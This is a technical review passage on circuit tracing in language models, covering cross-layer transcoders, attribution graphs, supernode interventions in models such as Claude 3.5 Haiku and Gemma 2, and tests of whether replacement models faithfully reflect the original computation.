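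For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads links first names to the titles before them, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the remaining attention patterns, so they suspect that other heads compensate when one fails.

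In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. This supports the mechanism Ameisen and colleagues had guessed. But error nodes obscured the inputs that the "correct answer" features receive from other tokens, so it is still unclear how the model works out that 1945 is right.

Each edge in the original graphs adds up the contributions of all attention heads, so it can't show which heads carry the input from one feature to another. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" supply the input to the features that signal whether the statement is correct. But one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Suppressing a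 "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one to the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help the model check whether 18+5=23.

Pairs of features explain a token's score, but not the attention pattern, because each token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares, gives "Sally" 67% of the attention. If one of the other tokens had a score of 4, "Sally" would get only 24%, although its own score and the pairs behind it would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for the other tokens too, but they have no automatic way of picking out the ones that matter.

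### Features that matter by being silent

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature did *not* fire. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are part of the explanation but don't appear in the graph. Global graphs that rely on co-activation have the same limitation.

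The edge formula works for any target, so one can add an inactive feature to the graph and see which sources pushed it below its threshold. It is hard to know which feature to add, though, because the CLT has tens of millions of features and nearly all of them are inactive for uninteresting reasons.

Ameisen and colleagues work around this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about the invented "Michael Batkin", and studying the features that are active on at least one of the two prompts. Features that fire for Batkin but not for Jordan may have been suppressed on the Jordan prompt. This works well if one already suspects the relevant contrast, but it makes the method less able to find mechanisms without a hypothesis. They also suggest looking for inactive features that would fire if a single other feature were ablated.

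When Marks and colleagues' method uses pairs of prompts, a node's score depends on the difference $a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, so a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt can still be important if it is active on the other. In an attribution graph, every edge from a source with $a_s = 0$ has weight zero.

### Software and costs

Anyone with a trained set of transcoders can use the open-source library circuit-tracer to compute and prune these graphs and to run interventions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes circuit-tracer as the reference implementation. The website Neuronpedia displays graphs for selected models and lets users inspect the features in them.

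Training the CLT takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. They estimate about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text. A CLT has many more decoder weights than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but it needs fewer features for similar results. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that CLTs give at least as good results for the compute they use, though per-layer transcoders or raw neurons can also produce useful graphs.

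Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open library that trains CLTs, generates descriptions of their features and passes them to circuit-tracer. They used it on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. The Llama CLT has about a million features and took 17 hours to train on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Training also requires a lot of storage, because it reads the inputs and outputs of every MLP for hundreds of millions of tokens. Compression reduced these from about 20 terabytes to 4, but the stored activations lost some accuracy.

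Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These are well above the scores for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so we can't conclude that the CLTs are better. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They also made each training step 2.9 times as fast by dividing the decoder differently among the processors and decoding only the active features. CLT-Forge still freezes the attention patterns, and its developers list attention attribution as an important next step.

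## Modules found in attribution graphs

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes play nearly the same role on the prompt, so researchers merge those that share a role into supernodes. A supernode is a candidate module, like the components that Deng and colleagues found by co-activation, and researchers have tested supernodes in much the same way, by suppressing them or replacing them with others.

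### Grouping nodes by hand

Ameisen and colleagues use a made-up acronym to introduce supernodes. Their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different case or context. On this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode.

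Researchers choose a criterion for grouping features that suits the mechanism they want to describe. They may group features that fire in similar contexts, raise the same output tokens, or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. The second condition matters when they add up the members' edges, because contributions of 3 and −3 would cancel and make the group appear to have no effect.

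They also tried clustering the nodes automatically, by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but no method produced the full range of groups they needed, probably because the right grouping depends on the question. On a prompt about computers, the same three "Digital" features might belong with features for software, and their first letter would be irrelevant. Decoder vectors are the same on both prompts, so clustering them can't make that distinction. Edges change with the prompt, but they don't show which of a feature's roles a researcher wants to explain.

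Grouping by hand is slow, and its results are hard to check. Ameisen and colleagues do not measure how coherent their supernodes are, leaving readers to judge. Labels can also be wrong. Using only text examples, they first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### Grouping nodes with probe prompts

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tries to replace the manual step by observing how features behave on related prompts. The method starts from an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B:

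1. Keep the features that account for most of the influence on the output.
2. Have a language model propose relevant concepts and write five to ten probe prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content, such as "The capital of California is" in place of "The capital of Texas is".
3. Record where each feature fires most strongly on each probe, and how concentrated its activation is.
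4. Sort the features into types by fixed rules, and name each group after the token it responds to or promotes.

A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. One that consistently peaks on function words such as "is", at layer 7 or later, counts as a "say X" feature, and another rule searches the nearby content words for X. Features with diffuse activation count as relationship features. If a feature doesn't meet the conditions on at least 60% of the probes, the method leaves it out. Birardi estimates that the process takes 10 to 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for an experienced person working by hand.

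On a prompt about Michael Jordan, Birardi compared the groups with two simpler clusterings of the same 39 nodes, one by cosine similarity and one by closeness of layers:

| Measure | Probe prompts | Cosine | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Members have similar activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Compactness (silhouette) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

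The silhouette score is high when features are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Birardi argues that clustering by layer scores well trivially, because it groups neighbouring layers. But the probe-prompt method has a similar advantage in the first two rows, because its rules sort features largely by where they peak and how they activate. A neutral test would compare the groups on something that none of the methods uses, such as the effect of ablating them. Birardi leaves interventions to future work.

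The replacement and completeness scores can't settle the matter either, because they depend on which nodes one keeps and hardly at all on how one groups them. Across five prompts, the selected features average 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs.

As a side result, Birardi found a correlation of only 0.02 between activation strength and influence on the output among the features examined. This matters for co-activation graphs because Deng and colleagues select the most active features at each token, and so may miss features that activate weakly but have a large influence. The correlation might be higher for their features, however, because they used SAEs rather than a CLT.

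### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic's best-known supernodes come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose successful cases to present, and they estimate that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. In the shorter one, Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through Texas, as they would if the model had memorised a link between the two cities.

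To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed supernodes by setting their features to a negative multiple of their original activations:

| Intervention | Other features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Not a capital |
| Exchange Texas for California | | Sacramento |

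The California features for the exchange came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Features for other places also worked, but those for places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

The Texas supernode therefore has a coherent meaning, a predictable effect and a working replacement. Replacing it also gives good evidence for the two-step route, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin".

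This evidence has an advantage over that of Deng and colleagues, who used the effects of ablation to decide which component represented a country. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes before measuring any effects. But the interventions all concern one question about capitals, so they don't show whether unrelated abilities would be unaffected. They also change whole supernodes, so they don't show whether the features' effects add up or depend on one another.

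Changes in other supernodes are weaker evidence than changes in the model's output, because the technique holds activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so the direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the output.

Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, uses the same route. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups, describe a graph of Gemma for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model activates Texas features before "say Austin" features and, like Haiku, also has shortcuts.

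### Parallel paths for Michael Jordan

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving it a probability of 65%. Two parallel paths lead to this answer. In the first, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote basketball, football and other sports. In the second, the name activates basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football". The first path supplies the kind of answer and the second selects the particular sport, similar to how Deng and colleagues' relation and country groups work together to produce capitals.

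When Ameisen and colleagues ablated either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot and the other supernode changed much less, as one would expect if the paths were separate. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect. A more demanding test would be to replace the Michael Jordan features with those of a tennis player, which should change the answer to "tennis" without changing the "sport" path.

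The Michael Jordan supernode is a doubtful module in other respects. It includes features for the name "Michael", for other celebrities, and for Michael Jordan along with unrelated things. One of them fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately include such features if they have something relevant to the prompt in common. This gives a better account of the prompt, but the group would have no single meaning elsewhere, and removing it could affect text about synergy.

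### The two paths of an addition

Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The last-digit path follows the same chain as the general addition graph, through a "_6 + _9" lookup table feature, where the blank stands for any digit. The other paths use less precise features, such as "add something near 57" and "the sum is near 92". The paths combine near the output to give 95, the only number that fits both the last digit and the approximate size.

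Suppressing the last-digit features on either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size features mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features had the opposite effect. These effects are local, as a module's should be, at least within one calculation.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6" features, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, as if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the "_9" features gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the particular digits. The experiment does support the claim that the paths are separate, since the tens digit stayed correct when the last-digit path was disrupted.

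The general addition graph used only sums in one format, so it could not show whether lookup table features have the same role elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "_6 + _9" feature also fires in many places with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it fires where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45, because earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also fires in a column of steadily rising costs.

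The most surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can calculate the publication year, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature is a reusable unit, because the replacement had the expected effect on a task very different from the original prompt. But the unit is much smaller than a supernode and covers only one entry of the addition table.

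How the model uses the result also depends on context. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". They also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result, because other features indicate that a multiplication follows. A component can therefore do the same calculation in two settings but affect the output differently, so it is risky to define a module only by its effect on the answer.

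The lookup table may be partly an artifact of the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs do not recover this structure. Transcoder training rewards sparse features that preserve information, without rewarding them for preserving the geometry of the space, so one continuous structure could appear as many separate features.

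### Antonyms in three languages

A larger set of exchanges comes from a prompt that asks Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found similar graphs in all three languages. Features shared between languages represent smallness, the request for an antonym, and largeness, while separate features track the language of the prompt and help select the right word. The researchers exchanged each part separately:

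| Part exchanged | Location | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym for synonym | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" for "hot" | Early layers, the token for "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language for another | First few layers, last token | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This tests recurrence better than Deng and colleagues' prompts do, because those were very similar to each other. The "antonym" operation also seems replaceable in Haiku, whereas steering towards synonyms or antonyms never succeeded in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is loose, though, because the models differ and the Haiku experiment tested the replacement on only one word.

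One weakness is how strong the intervention had to be. Lindsey and colleagues raised the synonym features to six times their normal activation to replace antonyms with synonyms, and the change took effect only at about four times. The graph is also incomplete at a crucial point, because the antonym features seem to influence the "large" features by changing where attention heads attend, which graphs with fixed attention patterns can't show.

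The features in the multilingual supernodes vary in how widely they are shared. Of 27 such features, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 are in all three pruned graphs. How stable a group looks can therefore depend on whether recurrence is judged by activity or by influence. Lindsey and colleagues also used a wider range of text to compare the features that fire on a paragraph with those that fire on its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

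### Shared and language-specific features in open models

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues made a broader study in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on the other four languages alone. They scored each feature by how evenly it fires across languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$, the normalised score for five languages is

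$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l.$$

A feature that fires only on Arabic scores 0, one that fires equally on two languages scores about 0.43, and one that fires equally on all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The proportion of English made little difference, and the model without English showed the same pattern, so shared features don't require a dominant language. Llama 3.2 1B also showed this pattern. In models with only four layers, the scores were similar across layers.

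The score alone doesn't show that a feature represents the same meaning in each language, since a feature for commas could score close to 1. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison handles this better because they measured how much more overlap there is between translations than between unrelated paragraphs. Harrasse and colleagues also computed attribution graphs for prompts such as a list of the four seasons, and found multilingual clusters in the middle of the graphs too.

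In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, the choice of output language depends mainly on a few features in the last layers, some of which fire on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. Haiku's language features were in the first few layers, but Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features only on some prompts. They set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. This substantially raised the rank of the right word in the new language, but to make it the top prediction, they usually had to change further features or search for the right intervention strength.

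A density cut can also remove language features like these. If a language makes up a fifth of a corpus and a feature fires on half of that language's tokens, the feature's overall density is 0.1. This is ten times the limit that Deng and colleagues use, so their method would discard the feature before looking for components. The feature also fails the usual test of locality, since removing it should affect nearly all text in the language. That effect is expected of a component that selects the language, so locality makes sense as a criterion only relative to what a group is supposed to do.

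### Planning a word in advance

The groups described so far represent something in the prompt or the next word, but a group might also represent a word that the model will write much later. Lindsey and colleagues found such groups when Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

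The researchers suppressed these features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they intervened on the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases, and the earlier words often changed to suit it. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the CLT lacks some of these features or because the model doesn't always plan.

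In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word somewhere beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text leading up to the word that fits it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature active on "Texas" might cause the model to say "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" anyway.

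They tested both conditions on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". Results differed by size:

| Parameters | Cases needing "an" | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always choose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Some right, more with size | Far fewer active when the model fails |
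| 14B | More than 80% right | Many active whether or not it succeeds |

Software classified a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either raised the logit of the planned word or had that word in at least five of its top ten examples. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to say "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of its failures. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice. Multiplying randomly selected active features didn't improve performance.

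An "accountant" feature might raise the logit for "an" directly, which would hardly count as planning. To test for this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects were much smaller than without freezing, so much of the influence must pass through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

The evidence from rhyming couplets was mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition. The models did not meet the second condition, because the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had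 features that seemed to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

The groups in the article task have a clear meaning and an effect in the expected direction. As far as Hanna and Ameisen can tell, the groups just represent the planned word and also fire on it outside planning contexts. So the "accountant" group may be a reusable component, but there is no sign of a general planning module that takes any word and arranges the sentence around it. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks that matter most for predicting text.

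### The same role with different features

Most of these groups come from one prompt or a few similar ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one input. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Finding out whether a group recurs requires looking at more prompts.

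Birardi did this for the Dallas prompt by replacing Dallas with Oakland. Of 39 features, 25 transferred. These were mostly in early layers, averaging layer 6.3, while the others averaged 16.4. Groups for "capital" and "containing" appeared on both prompts, but those for Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" did not. This is consistent with separate groups for the place and the question. But the test is rather easy, because both prompts contain the words "capital" and "containing", and features that detect those words should fire on both.

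In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve different prompts that Haiku completes with "during". In the graphs for these prompts, researchers would readily label a supernode "say 'during'". A general "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve prompts, but each feature was active on only some of them, and the features were less general in larger CLTs.

A supernode can thus have the same label on two prompts but contain different features. For example, features 1, 2 and 3 might promote "during" on one prompt, and features 3, 4 and 5 on another. Suppressing each set on its own prompt could remove the word both times, and both graphs would look correct. But the sets share only feature 3, so suppressing the first set on the second prompt might do very little. An experiment that forms a new supernode for every prompt can't detect this failure. Detecting it requires choosing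 a fixed list of features on some prompts and intervening with it on others, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they used English synonym features in French and Chinese.

The model could have a common mechanism despite the "during" result. Its features may respond to different contexts in which "during" is the right word, or the CLT may have split one general feature into several specific ones. A smaller CLT would probably split it less, but would also capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is to train features at several levels of generality at once, so a broad "say 'during'" feature could exist alongside the specific ones.

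## How well the graphs predict interventions

Each supernode experiment tested one mechanism on one or a few prompts. A pruned graph contains thousands of other edges that nobody tests individually. Their reliability depends on whether the replacement model, which the graph describes, responds to internal changes the way the original model does.

### Same output, different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, describes a risk that came with transcoders. A transcoder replaces one of the model's computations, and it can produce the right output by a different method, just as two programs can sort the same list correctly with different algorithms. An SAE only re-expresses activations, so badly chosen features make them harder to understand but don't give a false account of how the model computed them. Each transcoder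 has to match the output of a single layer, which limits how much its method can differ from the model's, but Olah shows that it can still be unfaithful.

In his example, the original layer computes the absolute value of each input, which takes two features per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one point $p$, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs all three values at once:

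$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The original layer does nothing special with $p$. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of three.

Comparing outputs on $p$ can't reveal the extra feature, but a perturbation can. Suppose only this feature is active near $p$, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, it correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original layer outputs $(0.5, 1, 1)$ in those positions, while the transcoder outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, because its second and third outputs wrongly depend on the first input.

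Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. The remaining features were still slightly distorted. He doubts a perfect match is desirable in a language model, because superposition probably adds many small derivatives that a good explanation should leave out.

### How accurate the transcoders are

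A replacement model can also simply fail to match the original model's output. The largest CLT agreed with the 18-layer model about 50% of the time on random passages from The Pile, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes the easy tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

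Reconstruction error measures accuracy one layer at a time, with the original model's activations as input. The largest CLTs for the two models had these averages:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The replacement model for Haiku, the subject of most of the case studies, is therefore the less accurate one. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance, which leaves a similar or somewhat larger share unexplained.

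A replacement model that imitates the original model's output more closely doesn't necessarily produce a more complete graph. In the joint report from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe fine-tuning per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the share of unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

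### Predicting the effects of ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more directly. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted the divergence best. Its direct edge to the output was the second-best predictor and its activation was the worst, which is another reason to be cautious about selecting features by activation.

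They then compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with how much ablating it changed those features' activations. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. This coefficient compares only rankings, so it can be 1 even if the graph has the sizes badly wrong. For example, influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would correlate perfectly with activation changes of 1%, 2% and 3%. The comparison also ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph distinguishes features that activate a target from those that suppress it.

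As in the supernode experiments, part of the agreement is built into the method. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, ablating A is almost certain to lower B as the graph predicts. The effect on C is a real test, because the prediction holds only if the original model's MLPs respond to the change as the transcoder features do. The correlation of 0.72 includes both kinds of effect. Still, in the examples Ameisen and colleagues plot, few pairs have a large influence and no effect, or a large effect and little influence.

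The results also depend on the choice of layers. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and the researchers fix the MLP outputs in a chosen range at their altered values. For this test, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they describe as arbitrary. A longer range includes more of the feature's direct output but blocks more of its indirect effects. When they suppressed "Analytics" features in the acronym prompt, they expected the effect on "DAG" to shrink once the range extended past layer 13, because the range would then include the "say DAG" features through which "Analytics" mostly acts, and these could no longer respond.

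### Perturbing both models

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared how the change spread. The two models matched exactly before the change, and attention patterns stayed frozen in both. The researchers perturbed one token at a time by adding a random vector to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing the activation of an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get a vector for each model's response.

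One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. (The detailed results for the largest CLT range from about 0.6 to 0.8 in cosine similarity.) These two figures fit together. If the responses $u$ and $v$ both have length 1, then

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2(0.8) = 0.4.$$

The replacement model's response is about the right size, but its direction differs from the original model's by 37 degrees. Its error is below the 1 that predicting no response would give, so the replacement model is informative but far from exact.

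The errors grow over further layers. The predicted direction of the response gets worse gradually, while its predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a perturbation adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it, making the total length about 32. If the original model divides by the new length, the next layer receives a perturbation of length 0.95. The local replacement model still divides by 10, so its next layer receives a perturbation of length 3.

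Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a response and clearly worse at predicting its size. Low reconstruction error therefore can't replace a perturbation test. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs after one layer but grew slightly faster in later layers.

These results are compatible with the many successful experiments on supernodes, because those experiments tested much less than a graph implies. They changed several features at once and mostly checked whether the others rose or fell, while a graph also implies how much each feature affects every other. The researchers also tried different layer ranges and typically used the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the graphs' predictions are reasonably good a few layers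 after a change and much worse many layers after it. A single edge between nearby layers therefore deserves more trust than a long path.

### Shorter paths in the Copenhagen example

The type of transcoder also determines which steps can appear in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". The average path from the prompt to the output, weighted by influence, has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

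The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. This repetition is useful because the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer rescales it before reading. If a Copenhagen feature writes a vector of length 2 when the stream has length 10, the vector is 20% as long as the stream. Once the stream reaches length 40, this falls to 5% unless later layers write the information again. A CLT can represent all this rewriting with a few features in layer 1 that write to every later layer.

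The shorter graph is easier to read and less likely to break. If one layer's transcoder has no Copenhagen feature, the seven-step path stops there, and the researcher can't trace it back to the prompt.

However, the per-layer graph also shows some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another from layer to layer. The CLT graph lacks this interaction. If the original model has it, the CLT gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

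An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. In the CLT, a layer 1 feature's activation determines what it writes to every later layer, so removing the Denmark information halfway through the model would leave that feature's contributions unchanged. If the two concepts reinforce each other, though, the removal should weaken the Copenhagen information in later layers.

### Does training reward shortcuts?

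*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper on the site of the machine learning conference ICML, argues that CLT training encourages such shortcuts. Its main example is a small network with a known mechanism. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and has to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer checks the pairs with four neurons:

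$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly but activated no second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in which each of the four inputs that should produce a positive answer had its own first-layer feature, and that feature wrote the correct values to both layers.

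For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If we set $e$ to zero between the layers, the original network computes $i = \text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. The CLT still outputs 1, because its output comes from a first-layer feature computed before the intervention. The two therefore give different outputs under an intervention on the intermediate step, even though their outputs match on every possible input without it.

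The paper attributes the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each feature according to the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. With equal activations, and ignoring the tanh in the penalty, the single feature incurs half the penalty of the four. An early feature that is already active can therefore write what later features would have written, with little added penalty.

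One proposed fix is to penalise the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, which removes the discount. In one informal trial on Qwen 3 models, such a penalty made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed to train CLTs. That would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

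The problem is harder to demonstrate in language models because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained under similar conditions had no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoder features were spread fairly evenly across layers. This evidence is ambiguous because a CLT that only merged repeated amplification, as it should, would also shift activity towards the early layers.

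In a more specific example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes features for forms of "sell" and features that promote present-tense verbs in a list. In the CLT graph, the "sell" features connect mostly to very early features, many of which just identify particular tokens. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model uses general grammar along with some memorised text, while the CLT graph suggests that it has simply memorised the passage.

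The verb features seem to represent something general. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, but they say they can't be sure which graph is right, because per-layer transcoders might add steps that the model doesn't use.

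In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives a different output from the original model, and said that unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that two different mechanisms can give the same outputs even on unfamiliar inputs. For example, repeated addition and the method taught in school both multiply any two numbers correctly. The reader's standard may be enough for predicting outputs, but removing or exchanging an intermediate step requires knowing that the step exists.

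### Replications by other groups

Several groups have since built attribution graphs for open models. In a joint report, Lindsey and colleagues write that the replications reproduce many of the original findings, although the graphs also contain uninterpretable nodes and gaps. Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and intervening on these features changed which kind of continuation the model wrote.

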